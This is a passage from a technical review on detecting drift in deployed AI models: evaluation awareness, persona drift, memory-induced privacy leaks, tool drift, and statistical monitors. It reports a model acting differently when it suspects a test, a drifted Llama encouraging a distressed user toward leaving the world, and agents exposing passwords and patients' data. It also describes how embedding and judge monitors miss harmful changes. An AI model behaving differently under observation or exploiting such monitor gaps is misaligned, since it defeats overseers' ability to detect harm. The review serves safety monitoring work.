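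In *SayDo* (2026), a safety test for models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its reasoning showed suspicion of a test and in 39% of the others. The tasks themselves could explain the difference, since some may be both easier to recognize as tests and easier to refuse. In one episode, a model wrote that it was in a simulated test and that refusing might be correct, then carried out the unsafe instruction.

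Kaplan looked for signs that test recognition had affected the drift results. Two AI judges rated the probes 6 out of 7, on average, for how much they looked like tests. Across the 30 self-interest questions, how test-like a question looked was almost uncorrelated with how much the answers drifted. The model's reasoning mentioned being tested most often, on 75% of probes, when 100 harmful medical exchanges preceded each probe in the conversation. Self-interest did not measurably change in that condition, with an equivalence bound of 2.5 points.

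This is some evidence against a large effect, but the study had no real user questions for comparison, and nearly all its probes looked like tests. Counting mentions also misses cases where the model recognizes a test but never writes that down. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns that a model's silence about being tested is not evidence that it is unaware. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites evidence that what models learn about evaluations in training may make them act more safely, even if they never mention a test.

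A tripwire that is not triggered is therefore weaker evidence of safety if the model may recognize the probes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. According to Kaplan, one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the model seemed to recognize the evaluation. Probes drawn unpredictably from real use would be harder to recognize, and internal readings might reveal a change that does not show in the answers. Neither Kaplan nor Nghiem and colleagues tested these defenses against a model that deliberately hides its drift.

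## Drift within long conversations and coding sessions

Persona drift occurs when a model moves away from its default assistant manner during a conversation or session, while its weights, settings and system prompt stay the same. For example, a model that normally says it has no favorite programming language may name one after hours of debugging with a user.

Persona drift is different from loss of information, in which a model overlooks or forgets something from earlier in a long context, such as what the user asked for. Anthropic's session bug caused a loss of information by deleting the agent's earlier reasoning. Either problem can occur without the other. For example, a model can start to talk differently while still remembering every file in a project. Tests of persona drift therefore use questions that the model can answer without remembering anything from the session.

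### Drift from an assigned role

Early work studied how well models keep to a role set by the system prompt. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which pairs of chatbots, each with its own instructions, talked to each other. LLaMA2-chat-70B and GPT-3.5 drifted significantly from their instructions within eight rounds. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to attention decay, in which the system prompt influences each new word less as the conversation grows.

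Those models are now old, but *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites later studies that found the same weakening in several kinds of model. In one of them, the models eventually returned to their default way of answering. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) followed three models for 100 turns and found a similar shift. Models with a sarcastic persona became less hostile, and models with a cold persona became warmer.

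The same change in behavior can therefore be a failure in one product and a recovery in another. An operator who has given the model a special role should use that role as the baseline and watch for a return to the default manner, while an operator who relies on the default should watch for movement away from it.

The software that presents the conversation to the model also affects drift. Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, had AI models play clients seeking advice and asked each client about its concerns, emotions and motivations before and during the conversation. They converted the answers to vectors and calculated

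drift = 1 − cosine similarity between the first answer and the later one

In the usual format, a client could confuse its own earlier messages with its partner's. When Luo and Laban labeled each message as the client's own or the partner's, drift fell in all three models they tested, with no change to the models' weights. The largest reduction, about three-quarters of a standard deviation, was in GPT-4o-mini's answers about emotions.

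### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, used internal readings to locate the default manner inside three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They began with 275 roles, such as consultant, gamer and ghost, and five system prompts for each. Every model answered 240 questions under every prompt, giving 1,200 replies per role. An AI judge checked whether each reply took on the role. Lu and colleagues averaged the activations over the replies that did, which gave one vector per role. They collected another 1,200 replies from the default assistant, with neutral system prompts or none. Using only the roles that the model had fully taken on, they then calculated

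axis = average activation of the default assistant − average of the role vectors

position of a reply = average activation over the reply · axis

A high position means the model is close to its default state. As a check, Lu and colleagues looked for the direction along which the role vectors differed most, without specifying which end was the assistant. They found a similar direction, with characters such as ghosts and bards at one end and consultants and reviewers at the other.

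Other AI models played the users in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The three models being tested drifted only slightly when they helped with coding or writing, and stayed within the assistant range. They moved much further away in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI. All three showed this pattern, whichever AI played the user.

The content of the user's latest message explained 53 to 77% of the variation in a reply's position, but only 10% of the variation in how far the reply had moved from the previous one. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept the model near its default, while emotional disclosures and pressure to describe its own experience moved it away. A low position may therefore reflect the current request more than the length of the conversation, although earlier replies also influence what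 the user says next.

The model can also move back. In one conversation, Qwen took on the role of an inside-information broker and gave unethical advice. After several ordinary requests for explanations, its position returned to the assistant range, and it then refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated runs.

### From position on the axis to harmful replies

Lu and colleagues tested whether distance from the default predicts harm. They gave each model a role and an unrelated question, followed by one of 440 harmful requests. The further the first reply was from the default, the more often the model answered the harmful request. The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52, so distance explained roughly 15 to 27% of the variation. First replies near the default very rarely led to harmful ones. But a model playing a demon gave more harmful answers than one playing an angel, even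 though both were about equally far from the default.

These models were playing assigned roles, so the correlation doesn't show how often a model that drifts on its own becomes harmful. Several case studies show that this can happen. In one, a simulated user in distress grew attached to Llama, whose position fell slowly as they talked. When the user spoke of leaving the world behind, the model encouraged the idea. Lu and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how common such harm is.

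The study also tested a correction, called activation capping, that keeps the model's position above a minimum. If the axis has a length of 1 and the minimum is τ, then

new activation = old activation + axis × max(τ − position, 0)

With a minimum of 10, for example, a position of 7 rises to 10 and a position of 12 stays the same. To choose the minimum, Lu and colleagues tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the positions of 912,000 default and role-playing replies. They also varied which layers they capped. They scored each setting on 1,100 jailbreak prompts that asked for harmful personas and on four tests of ability, covering instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

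Capping at the 25th percentile gave the best trade-off. It cut harmful replies by nearly 60% without reducing overall scores on the ability tests. Without capping, such jailbreaks had succeeded 65 to 89% of the time, so a 60% cut would still leave about a quarter to a third of the replies harmful. Lu and colleagues used the same prompts to choose the setting and to measure its benefit, so the figure may be somewhat optimistic. They then replayed the case studies with capping on. In the conversation about leaving the world behind, Llama's reply acknowledged the user's distress and suggested contact with other people.

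This is a reasoned way to choose a level for a correction, but the same level would make a poor alarm threshold. Lu and colleagues report that the level is near the average position of ordinary assistant replies, so roughly half of those replies would set off the alarm. This is acceptable for capping, which changes a reply only slightly when its position is just under the minimum.

### Copying a coding session

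Lu and colleagues used short, simulated conversations. *CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied 57 real sessions with the coding agents Claude Code and Codex CLI, donated by 29 people. The sessions ranged from 28 to 2,484 user messages, and most involved programming.

A probe inserted into a live session would become part of the context and could affect everything after it. Ding and colleagues therefore copy the session up to a chosen point and put the probe to the copy. They score the reply and discard the copy, so the original session is unaffected. They ask the same question after meaningless filler text with the same length and number of turns, and calculate

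drift gap = average score after filler − average score after the real session

The filler controls for the effects of context length itself. The main measure uses five questions, including which programming language the model likes best and whether it gets tired of helping with bugs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores each reply from 0 (an outright personal preference) to 3 (a fully assistant-like answer).

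Ding and colleagues gave 23 models the same Claude Code session of 1,242 user turns and tested nearly all of them at 12 places in the session. The session lowered 17 models' scores by at least 0.30 points. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Score after filler | Score after the real session | Drift gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | +0.83 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2.63 | 1.98 | +0.65 |
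| GPT-4o | 2.95 | 2.57 | +0.38 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.62 | 2.65 | −0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | −0.05 |

Llama and Opus 4.1 both had gaps near zero, but for different reasons. Llama stayed close to the assistant manner in both contexts, while Opus 4.1 talked about preferences even after filler. An operator who saw only the gaps would treat the two models as equally stable.

The size of the gap also depends on the baseline. For Claude Sonnet 5, it was about 0.2 points against filler and 0.68 against an empty context. Much of the difference from an empty context thus appears with any long text, even nonsense. The models could still answer simple factual questions, such as seven times eight, and the gap on those was zero for 21 of the 22 models tested.

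For most of the 23 models, the results show how the model responds to a session that another model wrote. Ding and colleagues did not test whether all 23 would drift in their own sessions.

### Early onset and compaction

Gradual drift should increase as a session goes on. Ding and colleagues tested for this in four Claude models at early points in the same session, with 25 replies per context at each point. The table gives the drift gap with its 95% interval.

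| Messages so far | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.68 (0.28 to 1.08) | +0.04 (−0.40 to 0.48) | +0.24 (−0.24 to 0.72) | +0.08 (−0.20 to 0.36) |
| 25 | +0.64 (0.28 to 1.00) | +0.68 (0.20 to 1.12) | +0.80 (0.36 to 1.24) | −0.08 (−0.28 to 0.12) |
| 1,500 | +0.84 (0.48 to 1.24) | +0.60 (0.16 to 1.00) | +0.80 (0.32 to 1.28) | −0.12 (−0.32 to 0.08) |

Three of the models had changed by message 25 and showed no clear increase after that. Sonnet 4.5 had changed after a single message, which looks more like an immediate response to a new kind of context than the effect of a long session. Across all 57 sessions, Sonnet 5's average gap was slightly smaller late in the session than early. A rule that restarts a session after a certain number of messages would therefore do little to prevent this kind of drift.

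Long sessions also go through compaction, in which the software replaces older context with a shorter version to make room. If the gap came from details in the old messages, compaction might remove it. Over 169 compactions, Sonnet 5's gap fell by an average of 0.03 points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 0.07 to a rise of 0.02. Ding and colleagues had decided in advance to treat any change within 0.08 points as negligible. But Sonnet 5's average gap was only about 0.17 points, so although the interval rules out a full reset, it includes a fall that would remove more than two-fifths of the gap.

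### How far the result depends on the judge

To check the scoring, GPT-5 rescored 190 of the replies. It gave the same score as Sonnet 4.6 on 61% of them and a score within one point on 94%. Cohen's kappa was 0.42, usually considered moderate agreement, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But the average drift gap was 0.32 points with both judges.

Small samples caused some of the judges' disagreements about particular models. With five replies per context, Haiku 4.5's gap was +0.80 according to one judge and −0.20 according to the other. With 125 replies per context, the judges gave +0.90 and +0.82.

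The choice of judge matters more when the gap is small. Sonnet 5's average gap over the 57 sessions was 0.17 points (95% interval 0.13 to 0.20) with the main judge. With five different judges, it ranged from −0.12 to +0.17, and their combined estimate was 0.04 (0.01 to 0.06). Whether a tripwire set at 0.10 fired would therefore depend on the judge.

Differences between models were more consistent. All the judges ranked Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 above Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 for drift. In September 2026, Ding and colleagues tested newer models on ten sessions using the main judge. The gap was 1.20 points for Claude Opus 5 (1.07 to 1.32), 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 (0.10 to 0.21) and 0.01 for GPT-6 Astra (−0.05 to 0.06).

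### Whether the change does harm

Naming a favorite programming language is harmless. Ding and colleagues warn against using their scores to certify a model as aligned or to call one model safer than another. Their threshold of 0.30 points is a tenth of the scale, and they do not link it to any level of harm.

The cause also seems less worrying than the word "drift" suggests. Shuffling a session's context, or replacing it with text from an unrelated session, produced about the same change in manner, so the model was responding to real work in general rather than to something that had gone wrong in that session.

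Real context can even help. Ding and colleagues took 25 points in a session where the agent's next tool call was on record and had three models make that call after seeing either the session itself or a GPT model's session on a different task. All three chose more accurate arguments, such as file names, after seeing the session itself. This comparison left out cases where either context produced no usable call. When those counted as failures, all three models still did better with the session itself, but the advantage was clear for only one. The advantage was also concentrated where the next step continued the same kind of task, so it probably came from useful information in the session rather than from a change in the model's manner.

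In chat without tools, the effect was harmful but mild. Ding and colleagues asked four Claude models for a single shell command with no introduction or formatting. The models followed this instruction 18 to 53 percentage points less often after real sessions than after filler. On the main session, the typical reply was also 2 to 8 times as long. Extra text can stop a program that expects only a command, as the formatting marks around GPT-4's code did in 2023. Sonnet 4.6 did not have this problem when the instruction specified the exact output, such as a fixed line of JSON.

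The results for Opus 4.1 cast doubt on whether the persona score can predict such failures. The model's drift gap was close to zero, yet it followed the formatting instruction 18 points less often after real sessions, and its typical reply on the main session was about 8 times as long. An operator who cares about valid output should test for it directly.

A short reminder can restore the score without a restart. Ding and colleagues inserted an exchange of about 78 tokens that included the statement that the model has no aesthetic preferences. This brought nearly every model close to the top of the scale, but the statement nearly gives the model the answer that the probes reward. In a separate test of four strict output formats, Sonnet 5 passed 82% of the time without a reminder, 90% with the reminder, and 89% with an unrelated exchange about converting units. The reminder is an easy first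 action when formatting fails, but a better persona score after it is weak evidence that anything else has improved.

### Two measures of persona drift that disagree

Lu and colleagues found that models stay near their default while coding, whereas Ding and colleagues found drift in most coding sessions. Session length is unlikely to explain the difference, since the drift in real sessions often appeared within the first 25 messages. The choice of models does not fully explain it either, because both studies include Qwen 3 32B. That model stayed in the assistant range on the axis in simulated coding conversations, but its average gap on the behavioral probes was 0.47 points (95% interval 0.45 to 0.49), and the gap was positive in all 57 sessions.

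The two studies may be measuring different things. Ding and colleagues tested this by pushing Qwen's activations back toward the assistant end of the axis. Its position on the axis recovered, but its score on the probes fell by 0.24 points. They intervened at only one layer, so a different correction might have worked. Still, the result gives no reason to expect a threshold set on the axis to also detect or limit a change in how the model answers.

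### Harmful context without harmful answers

If ordinary work can change a model's manner, a conversation full of bad advice might have a worse effect. Kaplan tested this on the unmodified Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning on. Each question followed 100 exchanges in which the model appeared to have given harmful medical advice. The baseline was the same model after 100 exchanges of correct advice.

The model's self-interest score differed from the baseline by 0.9 points in the more aligned direction, less than the 2.5-point equivalence bound. None of its 194 answers to new medical questions was harmful, though with a sample that size, the true rate of harmful answers could plausibly be as high as about 1.5%.

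However, the model ran out of tokens while reasoning, and so gave no answer, on 55 of 790 attempts at the battery (7%) and 46 of 240 medical questions (19%). After correct advice, it answered all of them. A monitor that scored only completed answers would have reported no change, so operators should track unanswered questions separately, with their own threshold. The missing answers also weaken the finding about harm, since nobody knows what the model would have written.

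The experiment covers one small model, and Kaplan did not repeat it with reasoning off. In the same study, reasoning hid most of the effect of harmful training, so it may also have protected the model here. The result still shows that harmful text in the context does not always lead to harmful answers.

### Where conversations between models end up

When two models talk to each other, no human steers the conversation back to a task. In 2025, Anthropic reported that more than 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanges of symbols. Researchers use the term "attractor" for an end state that conversations keep reaching.

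In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) looked for attractors in 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. They converted each reply to a vector and subtracted the average for its topic, so that the vectors would mainly reflect how the models debated. When a model debated a copy of itself, its conversations started in a similar place to those of other models but moved toward a region typical of that model.

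One of the paper's statistics is weaker evidence than it looks. It is the average squared distance between a model's end points and those of the nearest other model, divided by the spread of the first model's own end points. The paper treats values above 1 as a sign of separation, and all eight models scored between 1.5 and 4.1. But the average squared distance between two groups equals the sum of their spreads plus the squared distance between their centers, so the ratio can never be less than 1, even for groups that overlap completely. Better evidence is that repeated runs ended in similar regions and that debates with neutral roles still separated by model.

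Different models also influenced each other, but not equally. On average, two models ended about 24% closer together than they did when each debated a copy of itself. GPT-4.1 nano moved 67% of the way toward its partner's usual end point, while Claude Haiku 4.5 moved 27%. Claude Haiku often commented on the conversation itself, and its partners began to do the same. The debates did not consistently make the models' opinions more extreme, and the study did not measure harm.

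When several models work together, a better baseline than the first turn is a set of earlier conversations between the same models, compared at the same turn. The first turn is a poor baseline because even a normal conversation moves away from it. The baseline also has to include the version of every model, since replacing one can change how the others behave.

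## Drift from accumulated memory

Restarting a session does not remove drift that comes from an agent's memory, because the software puts the old notes into the new context.

*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent's accumulated memory works. The agent stores facts, preferences and events from an interaction, then consolidates them, which can mean summarizing, merging, updating or deleting entries. When a new request arrives, the software retrieves the entries that seem relevant, often by comparing embeddings, the vectors that represent texts. Errors can enter at each stage. A mistake that the agent writes into its own memory can affect many later answers, whereas a wrong retrieval from a fixed document collection affects only one.

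### How accurate notes cause a violation

Even accurate notes can cause harm. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant in a medical practice. Over several months, it stores notes on Patient A's diabetes treatment and her family's heart disease. Patient B, who also has diabetes, then asks about medication. The question resembles the notes on Patient A, so the software retrieves them, and the assistant includes her details in its reply.

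Al-Tawaha and colleagues divide such a failure into a precondition (the stored notes), a trigger (Patient B's question) and a violation (the reply). The precondition can build up for months without any visible effect, so a monitor that checks only live replies would detect nothing until the trigger occurs.

Summaries can create another kind of violation. In one example, an assistant processed two emails, one granting an employee £15,000 in severance pay and the other granting a colleague £25,000. It summarized them in its memory as a range for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the assistant promised £20,000, a figure that appeared in neither email. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) found that repeated consolidation can damage a memory even when all the underlying experiences are useful, because each rewrite can drop details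 and add false rules.

### The Enron mailbox

Counting violations over time is the simplest way to look for this drift, but the count can mislead. Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran two email agents, one with memory and one without, on 1,867 messages from one mailbox at Enron, the energy company that went bankrupt in December 2001. The messages dated from January 2000 to August 2001. Violations mounted for both agents. As Enron approached collapse, the emails became more numerous and more sensitive, which gave both agents more chances to fail.

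A cumulative count can never fall, so its rise alone shows little. The agent without memory had fewer violations throughout, which suggests that memory caused some of the other agent's violations. But this comparison does not show whether risk grows with the amount of memory, since more sensitive emails could also make the same amount of memory more dangerous.

### Snapshots, fixed probes and a run without memory

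To separate the two effects, Al-Tawaha and colleagues keep the questions the same and vary only the memory:

1. Clear the agent's memory and replay the first part of the message stream, such as the first 200 interactions.
2. Freeze the resulting memory, so that the agent can read it but not add to it.
3. Give the agent a fixed set of probes.
4. Give the same model the same probes, with the same settings but no memory.
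5. Repeat the procedure with a longer part of the stream.

Freezing the memory keeps one probe from affecting the next, as Ding and colleagues' session copies do for a conversation.

A violation counts as memory-induced if an AI judge flags the reply with memory, the same judge passes the reply without it, and the unsafe content matches something in the retrieved notes. Then

memory-induced violation rate = probes with a memory-induced violation / all probes

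If 12 of 40 probes produce such a violation, the rate is 0.30. The rate is zero by definition when the memory is empty. Like the negative flip rate, it counts only losses, so it does not fall when memory prevents a violation that the agent would otherwise have committed.

### Results for eight memory designs

Al-Tawaha and colleagues tested eight memory designs on the Enron emails and on two synthetic streams of about 4,000 messages each, one from a medical practice and one from a university registrar. They took a snapshot every 200 interactions and used 40 probes each time.

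On the synthetic streams, designs that search widely through old entries reached rates of about 0.3 to 0.5. With short-term memory, which keeps only a fixed number of recent items, rates often stayed between 0.1 and 0.2 and showed no clear rise. One would expect this of a memory that stops growing, but the agent also forgets useful information. Rates on the Enron emails were lower, at about 0.05 to 0.15, but also tended to rise.

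The order of the messages could also have caused the increase, so the researchers shuffled them, first in blocks of 50 and then one by one. Most of the upward trend remained, which suggests that the content of the memory was the main cause. The rate for MemTree, a design that arranges entries in a tree, fell substantially when the messages were shuffled one by one.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues also link higher rates to summarization. The evidence for this is weaker, because one of the designs with a steep rise retrieves only the original text.

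### How much the 40 probes can show

With 40 independent probes, the 95% interval is about 0.26 to 0.55 for a rate of 0.40 and about 0.07 to 0.29 for a rate of 0.15. The difference between broad retrieval and short-term memory is therefore probably real, but the ranking of the broad designs is uncertain.

Reusing the probes makes it easier to detect a change between two snapshots. But if no probe improves, at least six of the 40 must newly fail before an exact paired test reaches the 5% level. A rise of five failures, or 12.5 percentage points, could still be noise. Adding more snapshots averages out some of the randomness in the model's answers but doesn't reduce the uncertainty from having only 40 questions.

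The choice of probes also affects the rates. The study's stress-test set consists of harmless messages on which at least one design had failed in a pilot run, so its rates are a poor guide to how often violations occur in ordinary use. Rates on randomly chosen messages were lower but also rose.

The judge also overcounts violations. A human annotator checked 855 pairs of replies and confirmed only 81 of the 161 violations that the judge had labeled memory-induced. The annotator found none that the judge had missed, so the published rates are upper bounds. If only about half of the labels were correct throughout, a reported rate of 0.40 would correspond to a true rate of about 0.20. In the registrar stream, where the annotator confirmed only 29% of the labels, the same reported rate would correspond to about 0.12.

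In an audit by Al-Tawaha and colleagues, the judge wrongly flagged 35 of 772 safe replies without memory (4.5%) and 112 of 678 with it (16.5%). They argue that these errors raise the rate equally at every memory size and so cannot create an upward trend. But since the judge makes more of these errors when it sees retrieved notes, it might also make more as the memory grows. Checking its accuracy separately at each snapshot would show whether it does.

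### Coding agents with longer memories

In its tests of coding agents, the same study used a string search instead of the judge. It placed unique strings in files as fake passwords, then searched the agent's replies, new files and tool calls for them. The agents ran on OpenClaw and SecLaw, two platforms that keep an agent's memory in plain text files.

The danger comes from the agent's own notes. In one example, a user asks for a script that checks whether a service is running, and the agent saves a note on how to run it. In a later session, the agent follows the note and exposes passwords. Al-Tawaha and colleagues used 20 such tasks and surrounded the risky note with 0, 5,000, 10,000 or 20,000 tokens of harmless, unrelated developer work.

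The violation rate rose with memory length in all seven combinations of model and platform. With 20 tasks, each failure changes the rate by 0.05, so the individual figures are imprecise. GPT-5.4 leveled off at 0.10 on OpenClaw (95% interval 0.01 to 0.32) and reached 0.30 on SecLaw (0.12 to 0.54), a difference that could be chance. Seven increases out of seven are less likely to be chance, although all seven used the same tasks.

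The drift may occur because safety cues have less influence in a longer memory, or because routine work with configuration files makes handling passwords seem normal. Testing with a memory of the same length on an unrelated subject, such as gardening, would help distinguish these explanations.

### Preferences that leak into tool calls

*Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) used a control of this kind to test whether a user's personal preferences change the settings an agent chooses for an unrelated professional task. In one scenario, the memory contains the user's habit of skimming novels, and the agent must choose between quick and comprehensive validation before merging a large product catalog.

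Each of the 105 scenarios ran with no memory, with five or six biased memories, and with as many neutral ones. The neutral memories matched the biased ones in length, format and detail. For each condition, Dabas and colleagues calculated the share of critical settings that moved from their no-memory value toward a worse one. Then

tool drift = share with biased memories − share with neutral memories

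Across eight models, the share was 0.38 to 0.83 with biased memories and 0.05 to 0.12 with neutral ones. With 105 scenarios, the margin of error on each average is at most about 10 points, so noise cannot explain the gap. The neutral control measures the change caused by adding any personal notes at all, plus ordinary randomness between runs. Comparing only against an empty memory would have made all of that change look like an effect of the user's preferences.

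Some of the drift came from wording that the memories shared with the scenario, such as the word "quick". When the researchers removed this overlap by moving each set of biased memories to a different scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 85% of its drift and GPT-5.4 kept 41%.

These figures describe a worst case, because an AI system had revised the scenarios over several rounds to produce as much drift as possible in GPT-5.2. Dabas and colleagues warn against using the results to estimate how often drift occurs in real use. They also found that a small share of biased memories could cause nearly the full effect, so limiting the number of stored entries would be a poor safeguard.

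Telling GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant memories lowered its share of worse settings from 0.50 to 0.33, still far above the 0.07 with neutral memories. A separate filter removed every biased memory in the benchmark, but in 50 harder cases it kept only 61% of the relevant memories and let through 10% of the irrelevant ones.

### Testing one memory at a time

Removing the whole memory can show that memory caused a violation, but not which entry did. In *DriftGuard*, Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026) compare runs that differ in a single entry. They designed the method to find entries planted by attackers, but the same comparison can help trace accidental failures.

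To test how a memory affects an agent's behavior, researchers save the agent's state just before an action and continue from it twice. One run uses the retrieved memories unchanged. In the other, an AI model has rewritten one memory to remove the suspected harmful instruction but keep the useful facts. Deleting the whole memory would also remove those facts, making any change in behavior harder to interpret. The researchers record whether the next action changed, an attack stopped working, a rule violation disappeared, or a failed task now succeeded.

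Pan and colleagues repeat each comparison three times and take the majority result, because chance can also change what an agent does. This reduces the effect of chance but doesn't remove it. If chance alone changed the action in 20% of comparisons, a majority of three would still show a change about 10% of the time.

The method can also miss a cause. If two notes contain the same outdated address, rewriting only one changes nothing, so both seem harmless. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that testing memories one at a time does not capture such interactions.

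Replaying a task for every retrieved memory is too slow for live use, so they trained a model to predict the results before the agent acts. On the hardest of their three benchmarks, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent, about 4% of retrieved memories caused drift. At one setting, the predictor caught 55% of these memories and wrongly flagged 10% of the rest, so about four in five of its alarms would be false. That may be acceptable if an alarm only leads to rewriting a note, but not if it halts the agent.

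*ConMem* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison before the agent stores a memory. Suppose a user asks for a restaurant for a vegetarian colleague, and the agent is about to record that the user is vegetarian. ConMem writes three possible future requests: one where the memory should help, one where it should make no difference, and one where it could mislead. It then compares replies with and without the memory.

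ConMem matched people's decisions about what to store in 75% of 1,079 cases, with a margin of error of about 3 points. But people chose to store 72% of the memories, so an agent that stored everything would have done almost as well. When decisions to store and decisions not to store are weighted equally, ConMem scores 64%, compared with 50% for storing everything.

### Rath's stability index

Some monitors combine many signs of drift into one number. For example, *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) proposes an Agent Stability Index for systems in which several agents work together. The index has twelve components in four groups.

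| Group | Components | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Response consistency | Similarity of answers, stability of reasoning, accuracy of stated confidence | 0.30 |
| Tool use | Choice of tools, order of calls, settings | 0.25 |
| Coordination | Agreement between agents, efficiency of handoffs, keeping to roles | 0.25 |
| Behavioral boundaries | Answer length, new kinds of error, rate of human intervention | 0.20 |

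Each component runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfect stability. The index averages the components within each group, then adds up the group averages after weighting them. The first 20 interactions serve as the baseline, and an alarm goes off when the index stays below 0.75 for three consecutive windows of 50 interactions each.

Rath does not justify the weights or the threshold, and together they can hide a serious failure. If all three tool-use components fell to zero while the other nine stayed perfect, the index would be exactly 0.75, and no alarm would go off. The index also falls when behavior improves, because it measures change in either direction.

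In 847 simulated workflows, task success was 87.3% in stable systems and 50.6% in drifting ones, and detectable drift appeared after a median of 73 interactions. The paper's limitations section mentions data from enterprise applications in financial services, but the methods describe only simulation. The figures therefore follow from the simulation's assumptions and give no evidence of how often deployed agents drift. The reported link between drift and human intervention is also partly circular, because the intervention rate is one of the index's components.

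*Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) tracked a working agent's stability index alongside a log of software releases. The index moved in a few steps, whereas in Rath's simulation it declines continuously and at an increasing rate. One step came with a release in April and another around releases in late July, but a third, in late May, had no matching entry in the log. The study does not attribute the unexplained movement to the agent alone.

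### Embedding distance or violation rate

The first component of Rath's index compares the embeddings of answers to equivalent inputs. Some teams use this comparison by itself as a drift monitor, usually with the cosine measure that Luo and Laban applied to personas. It takes little compute and needs neither a judge nor a definition of a violation, but it often follows wording more closely than meaning. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested a working system's monitor, which was supposed to raise an alarm when rewriting changed an instruction's meaning. It caught none of 56 harmful edits (95% interval 0 to 6%). One edit changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug", and the two versions had a similarity of 0.96. The alarm required a similarity below 0.60, but the least similar harmful edit scored 0.83.

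The test sets were small, and a single annotator labeled them. Some other embedding models did better when Frias compared reversals with paraphrases that shared as many words with the original. The two strongest reached AUCs of 0.79 to 0.90, but no single threshold worked well across different kinds of text.

Distance from known safe replies has a similar weakness. In *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction*, Kadadekar (2026) measured how close replies were to the average safe reply. On two human-labeled datasets, this separated safe from unsafe replies about as well as guessing, with AUCs of 0.46 to 0.55. Using the difference between the average safe and unsafe replies raised the AUC to between 0.59 and 0.74. A monitor therefore needs examples of the harm it is meant to detect, and even then it may separate safe from unsafe replies only moderately well.

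In the medical practice, embedding distance would probably rank a harmless change in a reply as larger than a harmful one. Giving Patient B another person's dose might change only one number in the reply, while correctly applying Patient B's remembered preference for short answers might change almost every sentence.

The violation rate measures the harm directly, but it requires more probes. Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% with 80% power would take about 430 independent probes at each of two snapshots, or somewhat fewer if operators use the same probes at both and compare the results in pairs. Operators can avoid some of the judge's errors by adding fictional patients with unique details to a test copy of the memory and searching the replies for those details, as Al-Tawaha and colleagues did with passwords.

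The violation rate is therefore a better tripwire for accumulated memory than embedding distance, which can still help select replies to inspect. The baseline should be a run without memory or a fixed early snapshot, because a baseline that adapts to recent behavior could hide a slow increase in violations. If the rate exceeds the tolerance, the operator can restore an earlier snapshot or turn the memory off, then rerun the same probes to check that the violations have stopped.

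## Control charts and repeated testing

A tripwire on a violation rate works only if the operator keeps measuring the rate, and each measurement can cause a false alarm. An operator who tests an unchanged system once a day at the 5% level has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm within 30 days. Factories that inspected their output every day faced the same problem a century ago. The methods they adopted, known as statistical process control, also work for deployed models, although some textbook figures do not apply.

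### The Shewhart chart

Around 1920, Western Electric, which made telephone equipment for the Bell System, learned that repeatedly adjusting a process to correct departures from the average could make the product more variable. Walter Shewhart, a physicist at the company, devised the control chart in 1924 to show when a correction would help, according to the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Shewhart, Walter Andrew* (2008).

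Shewhart (1931), in *Economic Control of Quality of Manufactured Product*, describes writing the letter "a" repeatedly. No two letters are the same, but one person's letters vary within a range that distinguishes them from another's. A process is "controlled" in Shewhart's sense if we can predict from past experience the limits within which it will vary. Chance causes produce the variation inside those limits, and assignable causes produce additional variation that an engineer can trace and remove. In a deployed model, random sampling of words is a chance cause and an edited system prompt is an assignable one.

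The chart plots one measurement per period, such as a day's rate of harmful answers. Its control limits come from a reference period, a stretch of earlier data from a time when the operator believes the system was stable:

control limits = average ± 3 × standard deviation of the plotted measurements

A measurement more than three standard deviations from the average raises an alarm. If the measurements follow a normal distribution and the operator knows the average and standard deviation exactly, about three in 1,000 will raise a false alarm. Shewhart expected up to five in 100 when there is little reference data. He chose three standard deviations because, in a wide range of industrial processes, it roughly balanced the cost of searching for nonexistent faults against the cost of missing real ones. It may not strike the same balance for harmful answers from a language model.

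Control limits can also be too wide if the system changed during the reference period. Shewhart had 204 measurements of electrical insulation from a process that was not in control. Their overall standard deviation was 465, but an estimate from the variation within successive groups of four was 328. Limits calculated from the larger figure would have been about 40% wider and would have hidden some of the instability. An unnoticed model update during a reference period would widen the limits in the same way.

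### A shift from 2% to 3%

Suppose an operator sends a system 1,000 new, independent harmful requests every day, and the system normally answers 2% of them. The standard deviation of the daily rate is

√(0.02 × 0.98 / 1,000) = 0.44 percentage points

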